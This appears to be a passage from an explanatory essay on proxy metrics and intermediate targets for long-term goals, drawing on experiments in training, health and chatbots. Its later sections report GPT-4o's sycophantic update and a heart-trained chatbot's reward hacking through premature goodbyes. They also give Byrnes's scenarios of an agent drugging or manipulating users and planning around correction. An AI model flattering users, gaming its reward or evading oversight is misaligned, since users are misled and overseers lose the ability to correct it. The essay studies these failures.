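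When frailty is missing from the records, the programme may still have rough signs of it. Hung and Chen show how to use two such signs to correct the index. The first must reflect the hidden factor, must not be affected by the action or the target, and must appear in both datasets. The second must add no information about the outcome once we know the target, the background and the hidden factor, and it has to appear only in the old records. In their example of job training, the hidden factor is ability or motivation. Test scores from before the training could be the first sign, and a later survey of people's confidence in looking for work could be the second.

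Adjusting for a single sign of the hidden factor would remove only part of the problem, because the sign measures that factor with error. Two signs with unrelated errors agree only to the extent that both reflect the hidden factor, so their agreement shows how much correction is needed. When Hung and Chen applied the method to Job Corps, an American training programme, its estimates came close to the experimental results where the ordinary index was biased. The method still assumes that the action has no effect that bypasses the target. Researchers cannot detect such an effect, because no dataset contains both the action and the final outcome.

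Digital services often have a different problem, with hundreds of short-term measurements that are all noisy. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, treat clicks, purchases and session lengths as rough readings of a hidden state such as satisfaction, through which the action affects the outcome. If *k* readings have independent errors of equal variance, an index fitted to all of them recovers only a fraction

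*k* / (*k* + *v*)

of the true long-term effect, where *v* is the variance of one reading's error divided by the variance of the hidden state. When *v* is 4, one reading recovers 20 per cent of the effect, four recover 50 per cent and 36 recover 90 per cent.

Lal and colleagues recommend fitting the index with *ridge regression*, which penalizes large coefficients so that having many overlapping measurements doesn't produce erratic weights. In their simulations, this and similar methods clearly outperformed the common practice of keeping only the measurements that correlate best with the outcome.

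If the hidden state has only one dimension, underestimating every effect by the same factor does not harm training, because the ranking of policies stays the same. With several dimensions, the index gives too little weight to the ones it measures badly. Suppose a chatbot's developers have 30 readings of satisfaction but only one of loneliness, again with *v* equal to 4. The index then recovers 88 per cent of an effect on satisfaction and 20 per cent of an effect on loneliness. A policy that adds 1 point of long-term wellbeing through satisfaction and takes away 2 through loneliness lowers wellbeing by 1 point overall, but the index scores it at 0.88 − 0.40 = +0.48. Adding more readings of satisfaction would make this goal substitution worse.

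### Policies that keep acting

The surrogate index was designed for a single intervention, such as a training course, followed by a wait. But an agent keeps making decisions after the measurement window closes. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) concludes that surrogacy therefore fails in most reinforcement-learning problems. In its example, two policies pass through identical situations until the last step, when one earns 100 and the other earns nothing, so no earlier measurement could distinguish them.

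One proposed condition is weaker than ordinary surrogacy and applies only to the old policy and the new one. It requires both policies to have the same expected return after the opening period, given what happened during that period. Suppose more patients are recovering by the fifth day on a new drug than on the old one, and patients who are recovering by then do equally well afterward on either drug. The weaker condition holds, but ordinary surrogacy would also require these patients to do equally well if their doctors stopped treatment on the fifth day.

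In simulations of HIV and sepsis treatment, Nam and colleagues observed only 10 per cent of the full period and could still predict whether a new policy would beat the old one. Their condition, that the new policy resembles the old one after the observation window closes, did not hold exactly in these simulations. But a learning agent produces a long series of new policies, and each has to meet that condition. An agent that learns to do well inside the window and badly afterwards will break it.

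Companies with many finished experiments can avoid some of these assumptions by learning from those experiments. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studied 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company, and reports that both surrogacy and comparability fail there. To predict a new experiment's late effect, its method finds past experiments with similar early effects and uses the relationship between early and late effects in those experiments. The test used up to 20 days of data to predict the effect on day 55.

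This allows an effect to grow or fade after the window, as long as effects in similar past experiments did the same. But each experiment counts as only one data point, however many users it had. A chatbot company whose true outcome takes a year to observe would need many completed year-long experiments before it could fit the relationship.

### Sensitivity against agreement

Most companies choose their intermediate targets by checking which metrics have worked before. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, did this for a large recommendation system at Google. They wanted to predict the effect on daily active users, their "north star", as companies call the metric they most want to improve. (Daily use would itself be an intermediate target for anyone whose goal was users' wellbeing.)

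Each experiment lasted 30 days, and the researchers took the last seven days as the long term. They compared 70 short-term metrics across more than 300 experiments on two measures:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of experiments in which the metric changed by a statistically significant amount.
- *Agreement* is the correlation, across experiments, between the metric's short-term change and the north star's long-term change.

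The more sensitive metrics tended to agree less with the north star. The north star's own short-term value agreed most and was the least sensitive. Part of that agreement may be spurious, since early and late values of the same metric come from the same users and share some random differences.

Zito and colleagues then combined several metrics into a weighted average. They searched for *Pareto optimal* weights, meaning that no other weights would improve one measure without worsening the other, and picked one set. They tried this proxy on more than 500 experiments over the next six months. It was statistically significant 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star changed significantly, the proxy detected the change 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for the short-term north star.

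In these experiments the proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the long-term north star. Zito and colleagues have seen such reversals in other analyses, in fewer than 1 per cent of experiments. But a reversal can be detected only if the north star itself changes significantly, and in most experiments it may not. The proxy was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term north star and cannot have been significant in more than 100 per cent of experiments, so the short-term north star was significant in at most 12 per cent. If the long-term north star changes significantly in 5 per cent of experiments, a reversal rate of 1 per cent overall would mean reversals in a fifth of the experiments where they could be detected.

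The researchers advise teams to try larger or longer experiments before resorting to a proxy. They refit their own proxy every five or six months and recommend checking it against a long-term holdout that receives none of the changes the proxy approved.

Some metrics that agreed with the north star were too narrow to include in the proxy, so the team added them to its machine-learning systems as signals, and several improvements followed. But the 300 experiments tested only changes that engineers had designed, so the metrics may no longer agree with the north star after training.

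### Blending a proxy with the true outcome

Sometimes developers can measure the true outcome during the experiment, but too imprecisely to rely on it. They can then combine it with a proxy and give the true outcome more weight as the data accumulate. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, derives the weights for a company that launches a change whenever the blended effect is significantly positive. To a close approximation, the weights that bring the largest total gain in the north star are proportional to

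[Σ + (1 + *z*²) × 2Ω/*n*]⁻¹ Γ.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects on the two metrics across past experiments. Ω is the covariance matrix of the two metrics across individual people, so 2Ω/*n* is the noise in an experiment with *n* people per group. Γ lists how closely the true effect on each metric follows the true effect on the north star. The number *z* is the significance threshold, in standard errors. A stricter threshold increases the penalty on noise, which shifts weight towards the proxy.

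In Chou's main simulation, the true effects on the proxy have a standard deviation of 1 and those on the north star 0.1, with a correlation of 0.8. The noise variance per person is 25 for the proxy and 16 for the north star, with a covariance of 8, and *z* is 1.645. With these values, the formula reduces to

proxy's weight = 2,471 / (*n* + 1,668),

and the north star gets the rest. Below about 800 people per group, the proxy gets all the weight.

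| People per group | Proxy's weight | North star's weight | Proxy's share on a common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 73% |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 20% |

The second and third columns are easy to misread, because the weights multiply effects measured on different scales. A typical effect on the proxy is ten times as large as a typical effect on the north star. With 10,000 people per group, a typical proxy effect therefore adds 0.21 × 1 = 0.21 to the blend, while a typical north-star effect adds only 0.79 × 0.1 = 0.08. The last column allows for this difference, and shows that the proxy still dominates the decision at a size where its weight looks small. (Chou's simulations stop at 20,000 people per group, so the last row extends the formula beyond them.)

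Relying on the proxy alone becomes more dangerous as experiments grow. On the simulation's figures, a test of the proxy alone would approve a change that has no effect on the north star 28 per cent of the time with 1,000 people per group and 42 per cent of the time with 10,000, although the test's nominal error rate is 5 per cent. This happens because the proxy did move in these cases, and a larger experiment detects the movement more reliably.

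Chou applied the method at Netflix to 15 experiments with 50 treatment groups. The north star was plays, which matter more to the company, and the proxy was clicks, which were about six times as sensitive. At the median size of 5 million people per group, the best blend gave clicks a weight of 52 per cent. That weight fell to about 10 per cent at 25 million people per group and rose to 100 per cent below 2 million.

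If a company needs data from millions of people to use a north star metric that it can observe within weeks, most developers would give an outcome with a weaker signal a weight close to zero. They cannot include an outcome that takes a year to appear in the weighted target until that year has passed.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Blending accepts some distortion in exchange for a clearer signal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that one kind of extra reward causes no distortion at all. In *potential-based shaping*, the designers give each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which expresses how promising they think it is. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

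*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *γ* is the discount factor used in training. Over a run of *T* steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

*γ*^*T* Φ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designers set the potential to zero at the end of the run, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The agent's decisions do not affect where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

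Suppose the health programme assigns a potential of 10 to a patient who is taking her medicine and 0 to one who isn't, without discounting. The agent gains 10 points when she starts, loses 10 if she stops, and gains 10 again if she restarts. At the end of the year it loses the last 10, so its total is zero. A simple bonus of 10 for every start would have given the agent 20 points, and it could have gained more by letting patients lapse and persuading them to start again.

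The extra rewards can still speed up learning, because they arrive immediately and are offset only later. If the potential accurately predicts the future return, an agent that learns step by step finds out at once whether a decision helped. A poor potential may slow learning but does not change which policy is best.

This guarantee limits how much shaping can help when the goal is diffuse. If the algorithm scores each action by the total reward that follows it, shaping only subtracts Φ(*s*) from the score, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the noise that the baseline cannot predict. The agent can escape that noise only by relying on the potential instead of waiting for the true outcome. For example, if training counts only the first 30 days, the agent keeps the 10 points for a patient who starts her medicine, because the later step that would subtract them is not counted. The potential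 has then become an ordinary intermediate target, and the proof no longer applies.

### Milestone rewards for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents often reward progress without any such guarantee. An agent in the household simulation ALFWorld may have to find a mug, heat it and put it on a shelf. If the reward comes only at the end, an agent that finds and heats the mug but picks the wrong shelf scores the same as one that wanders about. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* that at least 39 per cent of runs under standard GRPO were partial successes of this kind.

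Their method, BEACON, divides each run at *milestones*, such as picking up or heating an object, which a simple program detects from the simulator's responses. If an action comes *j* steps before the next milestone, it earns

*R* × 0.95^*j*,

where *R* is a fixed reward. Actions after the last milestone earn nothing. The method then combines two comparisons. One compares the run's final result with those of other attempts at the same task, as GRPO does. The other compares the action's milestone reward with the average reward per step in runs that reached the same milestone.

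The second comparison removes the incentive to reach a milestone slowly. An agent that takes 5 steps earns 4.5*R* in total, while one that takes 20 steps earns 12.8*R*. Per step, however, the quick run earns 0.90*R* and the slow one 0.64*R*. Subtracting the average of these two rates from the reward at each step makes the quick run's total positive and the slow run's negative.

Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested variants of the method. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

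| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final result only | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| BEACON | 91.4 | 75.6 |
| BEACON with half the milestones missing | 82.8 | 68.3 |
| BEACON with milestones at random points | 74.2 | 57.6 |
| BEACON without the final result | 23.4 | 67.9 |

Milestones helped most on the longest ALFWorld tasks, where success rose from 53.5 to 92.9 per cent. These results come from one training seed and 128 evaluation samples, so differences of a few points could be luck, but the main gains are much larger.

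In ALFWorld, the agent trained on milestones alone did far worse than the one that ignored them. Wang and colleagues explain that such training can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. In WebShop, where each milestone brings the agent closer to the right product, training on milestones alone beat GRPO. Training on milestones alone can therefore help the agent or teach it a different goal, depending on how well the milestones fit the task.

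BEACON assumes that once an agent reaches a milestone, its chance of finishing depends on its current state and not on how it got there. This assumption is nearly the same as surrogacy. It is plausible when the milestone is heating a mug, since the mug is equally hot however the agent found it. It is less plausible when the milestone is a patient keeping an appointment, because a nurse who frightens her into keeping it may make her avoid the next one.

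The final result corrected BEACON's milestones because ALFWorld reports that result exactly after every attempt. With a diffuse goal, noise would hide that correction, and training would resemble the case in the last row of the table. Developers could not tell beforehand whether their task was more like ALFWorld or WebShop.

### Oralytics, a tooth-brushing coach

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. An electric toothbrush records each session, and twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushes, an algorithm decides whether to send a message. Each person takes part for 70 days, which gives 140 decisions. Dental disease develops far too slowly to serve as the reward, so Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, chose brushing quality:

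*Q* = the number of seconds spent brushing, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180.

The maximum keeps the algorithm from encouraging people to brush too much. The researchers considered rewarding people for brushing all four areas of the mouth evenly, but left this out because the brush could record evenness only when it was near its docking station. In a pilot study, this measurement was available for only about 82 per cent of sessions. Someone who brushes the same few teeth for three minutes can therefore get the full reward.

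People may also start to ignore an app that sends too many messages. The algorithm cannot learn this for itself, because it is a *contextual bandit*, which considers only the reward that immediately follows each decision. A more complex algorithm could take later effects into account, but the researchers expected too little data to train one. They instead subtracted a penalty whenever the algorithm sent a message to someone who had recently received many:

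- *ξ*₁ points if the person had been brushing well and had received messages at more than about half of recent decision times;
- a further *ξ*₂ points if the person had received messages at more than about 80 per cent of them, however well he or she had been brushing.

"Recent" means the previous 14 decision times, with more weight on the latest. The researchers planned to set both penalties at 100. A message to someone above the 80 per cent limit would then have to add at least 100 seconds of good brushing to be worth sending. For a good brusher above that limit, the penalties would total 200, more than the highest possible score for a session, so no message could be worth sending. The penalty therefore works almost as a rule against frequent messages.

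Unlike potential-based shaping, the penalty changes which decisions score best. It stands in for future harm that the algorithm ignores, so a reward that differs from brushing quality can lead to better brushing over the 70 days. Trella and colleagues tested this on simulated users and judged the results by brushing quality alone, leaving out the penalty. Using no penalty gave the worst results in every simulation.

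This result was partly built into the test, because the simulated users became less responsive past the same limits that triggered the penalty. The simulations show that the penalty helps if the researchers guessed correctly when people tire of messages, but not whether that guess was right. The researchers based the simulated users on 13 real people, none of whom had received any messages, so they also had to assume how well messages work.

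*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first trial, which enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles and ran from September 2023 to July 2024. The algorithm pooled everyone's data and updated its policy weekly. An engineering fault spoiled the data for seven people.

A larger randomized trial began in January 2026 and should finish in September 2027. Planned enrolment is 230 people, according to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the trial's registration. All participants use the toothbrush and an app that records their brushing, but only one group receives the coaching. The comparison can show whether the coaching as a whole improves brushing. A longer study would be needed to show whether better scores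 on this measure mean less dental disease.

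## How often intermediate targets part from the goal

Unlike the Oralytics researchers, some online platforms have run experiments long enough to compare a change's early and late effects. *Evaluating for the long term* reports the conclusions of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities who met for a day. Most of them did not consider it a common problem for a change to raise a metric at first and lower it later, or the reverse.

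In 95 per cent of 200 experiments at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Microsoft's researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a significant effect had become a significant effect in the opposite direction. The experts thought that published work overstates how common reversals are because they are more interesting.

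The Netflix figure is less reassuring if few of the tests led to a launch. If one test in ten led to a launch at each date and the two decisions were unrelated, they would still agree 82 per cent of the time, mostly on not launching. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so even a 5 per cent disagreement rate would mean that a longer test would have changed at least 500 decisions. The evidence is also selective, because companies usually stop experiments that are going badly and save long ones for their most important changes. The experts say that systematic public evidence is scarce.

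### Early gains and later losses

The workshop identified some kinds of change whose effects are more likely to reverse, including changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive charging in games (which raises revenue until players leave) and some pricing experiments. The table shows the best-documented cases.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
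| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than a holdout after three months |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | More searching to finish the same task | Fewer return visits |

In each case, the version that looked better at first made people less willing to come back. The largest effect in Facebook's experiment came from dropping its penalties on clickbait and on "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. An agent trained on watch time over three weeks would have learned to promote the videos that YouTube rightly demoted.

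An early effect can also mislead when it has the right direction but the wrong size. When the music service Pandora varied the number of advertisements its listeners heard, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. If extra advertisements earn $3 per listener and appear to cost $2 in lost listening after two months, they look profitable, but they lose money if that cost later grows to more than $4. Researchers also used the experiment, which ran for 21 months, to check predictions based on ordinary records. Those predictions were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even when they allowed for many differences between listeners.

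### Gaming a metric that used to predict well

One workshop participant described how a good metric can stop working. Suppose that in past experiments, activity on day 7 and day 60 rose together because good features raised both. A team that wants to raise day-7 activity then starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but there is no reason to expect much change on day 60.

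The experts generally agreed that a short-term metric predicts well only among experiments of the same kind. A metric that works for notifications may be very misleading for ranking changes, and it can go out of date even among notification experiments. This limits what the Netflix figure implies for training, because an agent that searches thousands of policies for the highest day-7 activity will look for the kind of trick that breaks the past relationship between that metric and long-term results.

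### Returning users are not the same as happier users

The late outcomes in these experiments are business measures. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how platforms translate a goal into measures at several levels. The company wants more daily users. Its teams compare their work with a holdout group over six to twelve months, decide on individual launches after one or two weeks, and give the ranking algorithm a quantity it can calculate for each post, such as the probability of a click. If the goal is wellbeing, daily use is also a proxy.

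People return to a service because it is useful, but also out of habit or because their friends are there. They may even engage more with things they dislike. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

Checking the link between daily use and wellbeing is difficult because ranking changes typically move wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in wellbeing between users of its new "meaningful social interaction" ranking and a holdout group kept off it for six months. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey would probably have detected an effect of 0.018 standard deviations or more. This fairly precise result suggests that a platform can change what people see and how much they use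 it while barely changing their wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues caution that such experiments miss some wider effects on society.

### CAST: the drugs that hit their target

Medicine offers a clearer test because deaths are easy to count. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, expecting this to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it did.

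The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient, and they randomized only patients whose extra beats had fallen by at least 80 per cent. The drugs had therefore already achieved the intermediate target in everyone who entered the comparison. Half of these patients then took the drug and half took a placebo. The trial's 1991 report gives these results after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
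|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms | 43 | 16 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart. The drugs suppressed them but also appear to have provoked other, fatal rhythms. This is a case of the surrogate paradox in which the harm came through a route that did not involve the extra beats, so measuring them better would not have revealed it.

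The trial found the harm quickly because it was so large. If the drugs had raised the death rate by a tenth as much, from 3.5 to about 4.0 per cent, a trial would have needed about 24,000 patients per group to detect the increase. Doctors could have gone on prescribing the drugs for years while every patient's heart monitor showed an improvement.

### ARMMAN: scheduling health calls in India

A maternal health programme in India has had better results from an intermediate target. The non-profit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom stop listening. Staff can phone to encourage them, but there are far more women than they can call, so an algorithm chooses whom to phone each week. The algorithm is designed to keep as many women as possible engaged, which means listening to a message for more than 30 seconds.

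In a seven-week field study of 23,003 women, published in 2022, Aditya Mate and colleagues found that the algorithm reduced the number who stopped listening by about 30 per cent compared with ARMMAN's usual practice. It was still unclear whether more listening improved anyone's health. *Beyond Listenership*, a follow-up study published in 2025, surveyed mothers and found that the calls the algorithm scheduled made women significantly more likely to take iron or calcium supplements after giving birth and improved their understanding of important health topics.

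These are still intermediate outcomes, and mothers may have answered the survey too favourably. But these outcomes are two steps closer to health than listening is, and they moved in the right direction. One reason may be that the algorithm can only decide who gets a call, so it cannot make the messages more entertaining and less useful.

The algorithm can still choose the wrong women. Suppose a call would persuade one woman to hear five more messages, each worth 1 point of health to her, and another to hear two more, each worth 4 points because she has no other source of advice. The algorithm phones the first woman because she would hear more messages, and gains 5 points, although phoning the second would have gained 8. This error reduces the programme's benefit but leaves nobody worse off than before the programme began, so it is closer to a useful bias than to the deaths in CAST.

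### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can say almost anything, so it has many ways to raise a score. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

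The GPT‑4o update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

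The ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company noticed within days because the increase in sycophancy was obvious. An update that made the model only slightly more flattering would have passed the same tests and given users much less to complain about.

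In a more controlled experiment at Meta, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot partly on "love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to replies. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. The researchers chose hearts because people who gave them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week, a stronger link than for a thumbs-up. They trained a model to predict hearts and tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none optimized for hearts. The average score the model gave each version had a correlation of 0.95 with that version's rate of hearts in live use.

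The researchers then gave these predictions different weights in training, alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a chatbot trained on users' heart reactions. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations, and it said goodbye to people who had just greeted it. The paper calls these goodbyes reward hacking. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

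The goodbyes were an easy flaw for the researchers to spot, but they explain little of the gain. Messages with "bye" in them were twice as likely to get a heart, so adding a goodbye to another 2 per cent of replies would raise the number of hearts by only about 2 per cent. Most of the other 26 points probably came from a more cheerful tone, which was the most visible change in the replies. Users may have been happier, or the chatbot may have learned to flatter them, and a count of hearts does not show which.

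OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares less about time spent than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. This measure is close to the true outcome for someone who needs a spreadsheet fixed. It is less accurate for a user who has quarrelled with her sister, since she may have come to be told that she was right. OpenAI also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, which doesn't distinguish users who come back because the chatbot helped from those who come back because it always takes their side.

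### Newer evidence

Meta has since published a longer record, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, which Meta measured in seven-day trials. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement, by up to 19.4 per cent on a measure of how deeply people engaged. The main training reward came from a model that predicted which replies annotators would find more engaging.

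Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies higher in more than 70 per cent of comparisons, the highest rate so far, but engagement fell when real users tried it. Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60 per cent and treats anything above 65 per cent as a warning.

Their reward models also lost accuracy quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred reply 72.5 per cent of the time on conversations from that batch, but only 55.8 per cent of the time on a batch from two months later. For live chats between annotators and the model, accuracy fell from 60.8 per cent to 50.0 per cent, no better than guessing. Retraining on new data restored accuracy each time.

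Meta could catch the problem with version 12 because it could measure engagement within a week. If the goal had been users' wellbeing a year later, version 12 would have looked like the best model yet.

Two other studies tested more directly whether approval tracks users' interests. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user with ones that avoided it. The relationship-seeking chatbots put people in a better mood, by 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit shrank with each session. After a month, they had made no discernible difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). An agent trained on users' mood would learn to seek relationships, and its users would be no better off. The intervals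 rule out large harm, but not a loss of 0.03 standard deviations in emotional health.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions. In some conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk were more likely than usual to get a thumbs-up.

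The link between risky conversations and higher ratings is a correlation, and people may be more generous with ratings in personal conversations. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that some users may want to defer to the chatbot. Still, a developer who trained on these ratings would reward the risky conversations more than the average one. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did not reliably prevent this, since it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

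### Silver and Sutton's proposal

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that when experts judge an action before seeing its consequences, the agent can never discover a strategy that the experts fail to appreciate. They propose replacing these judgments with *grounded rewards*, which are signals from the environment. A health assistant might learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity; a language tutor might learn from exam results; and a scientific agent working to limit global warming might learn from carbon dioxide measurements. A person's report can also count as grounded if it describes a consequence, such as how a cake tasted.

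No single signal captures what a user wants, so the proposal has two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximizes a combination of signals. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts the combination. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = *w*₁ × (heart rate score) + *w*₂ × (hours of sleep) + *w*₃ × (steps taken).

If the agent pushes its user to walk until she is exhausted, she says she is unhappy, and the system lowers *w*₃. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback can guide a large amount of independent learning in this way. They also expect agents to follow their users for months or years and to accept short-term losses for long-term gains, so the proposal is meant for the kind of goal that short experiments miss.

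For diffuse goals, the available signals have the problems described in earlier sections. Heart rate and steps are intermediate targets, which can diverge from the goal. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air is much closer to the true outcome, but it is far too noisy. Raising it by one part per million takes about 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The 100,000 thermostats that delay their heating save 7,300 tonnes a year, or about a millionth of a part per million, while the annual rise varies by roughly half a part per million for natural reasons. By the sample-size formula, detecting the thermostats' effect would take more than four trillion years under each policy. A scientific agent that invented a cheap way to capture carbon could have a far larger effect, but it would have to choose its experiments using some earlier signal, such as a simulator's predictions.

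### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the plan would fail dangerously with a sufficiently capable agent. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he describes how an agent could exploit each of the proposed signals. It could raise a step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker, or raise a sleep score by drugging the user. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could pressure or manipulate her into improving it.

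Byrnes argues that adjusting the weights does not help if every available combination leads a powerful agent to behave badly. He compares a space of 100 possible signals to a "100-dimensional snake pit", where a clever way of choosing between the snakes does not help. Silver had suggested in a podcast that an agent whose goal was human wellbeing would notice when it caused distress and change course, though he added that much more research was needed. Byrnes replies that the agent must also measure "distress" somehow, so it can exploit that measure too.

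The theorem by Skalse and colleagues supports part of this argument, since it implies that any weighting of the wrong signals gives a reward that can be hacked. But Silver and Sutton's approach relies on users noticing each problem and correcting it before it does much damage, so no single set of weights has to stay safe forever.

Byrnes agrees that this cycle of training an agent, checking its behavior and fixing the reward works well today, but he expects it to fail when agents can plan around the people who might correct them. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how capable the agents are. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports Silver and Sutton's more hopeful view that agents in constant contact with the real world could learn to recognize unintended consequences and adjust.

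### Can users correct a drift they cannot feel?

The cycle can also fail with agents that cannot deceive anyone, if users do not notice the problem. A user will object to exhausting walks, but she is less likely to object if each month's retraining lowers her wellbeing by 0.01 standard deviations. After three years she would have lost 0.36 standard deviations, though no month would have felt different from the one before.

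Her ratings might still reflect the change. Suppose she rates her satisfaction every week for a year, with 26 weeks under each of two reward functions. By the sample-size formula, a difference between her two average ratings is reliably detectable only if it is at least about 0.78 of her normal weekly variation. With 10,000 users and independent ratings, the smallest detectable difference falls to about 0.008. So developers can detect a change in users' combined ratings that no single user notices, much as Kagan's victim reports discomfort in slightly more trials out of a hundred. But the developers would need a holdout group, and they would be choosing one reward function for everyone, which gives up the personal tailoring that makes the proposal attractive.

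Pooling only works if ratings fall when wellbeing does, and the chatbot studies give reason to doubt that they do. Relationship-seeking chatbots improved users' mood without improving their health. Sharma and colleagues found that some users adopted false beliefs that Claude had validated, then acted on them, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret, so their feedback would reinforce the validation.

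Unhappy users may not say so, either. Cunningham and colleagues report that negative reactions on Facebook were used about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. Some harms fall on people who give no feedback. The sister in the chatbot example never rates the conversation. A household can tell the thermostat when the rooms are cold but cannot feel the emissions from a power plant, so its feedback would train the thermostat to keep the rooms comfortable even when that harms the climate.

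### When to expect divergence

These cases are too few and too selectively chosen to show how often intermediate targets fail in general, but they suggest which conditions make failure more likely.

The evidence is strongest for strong optimization, because Meta varied it directly. When Meta tripled the weight on hearts, the gain in hearts slightly less than tripled, but the loss in helpfulness quadrupled. Version 12 of its social chatbot failed where the reward model's rating was highest. Most product experiments, by contrast, test one change that a person designed, which helps explain why Netflix's early and late decisions nearly always agreed.

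New kinds of action make a target less reliable even under modest optimization pressure, because the evidence for the target comes from past behavior. A notification every seven days, for example, was unlike the features that had made day-7 activity a good predictor. ARMMAN's algorithm, by contrast, could only choose who received a phone call from staff, which was already a familiar action. Developers can watch for this problem during training by checking, as Meta did, whether the reward model's scores still match annotators' judgments on fresh examples, although those judgments may differ from the true outcome.

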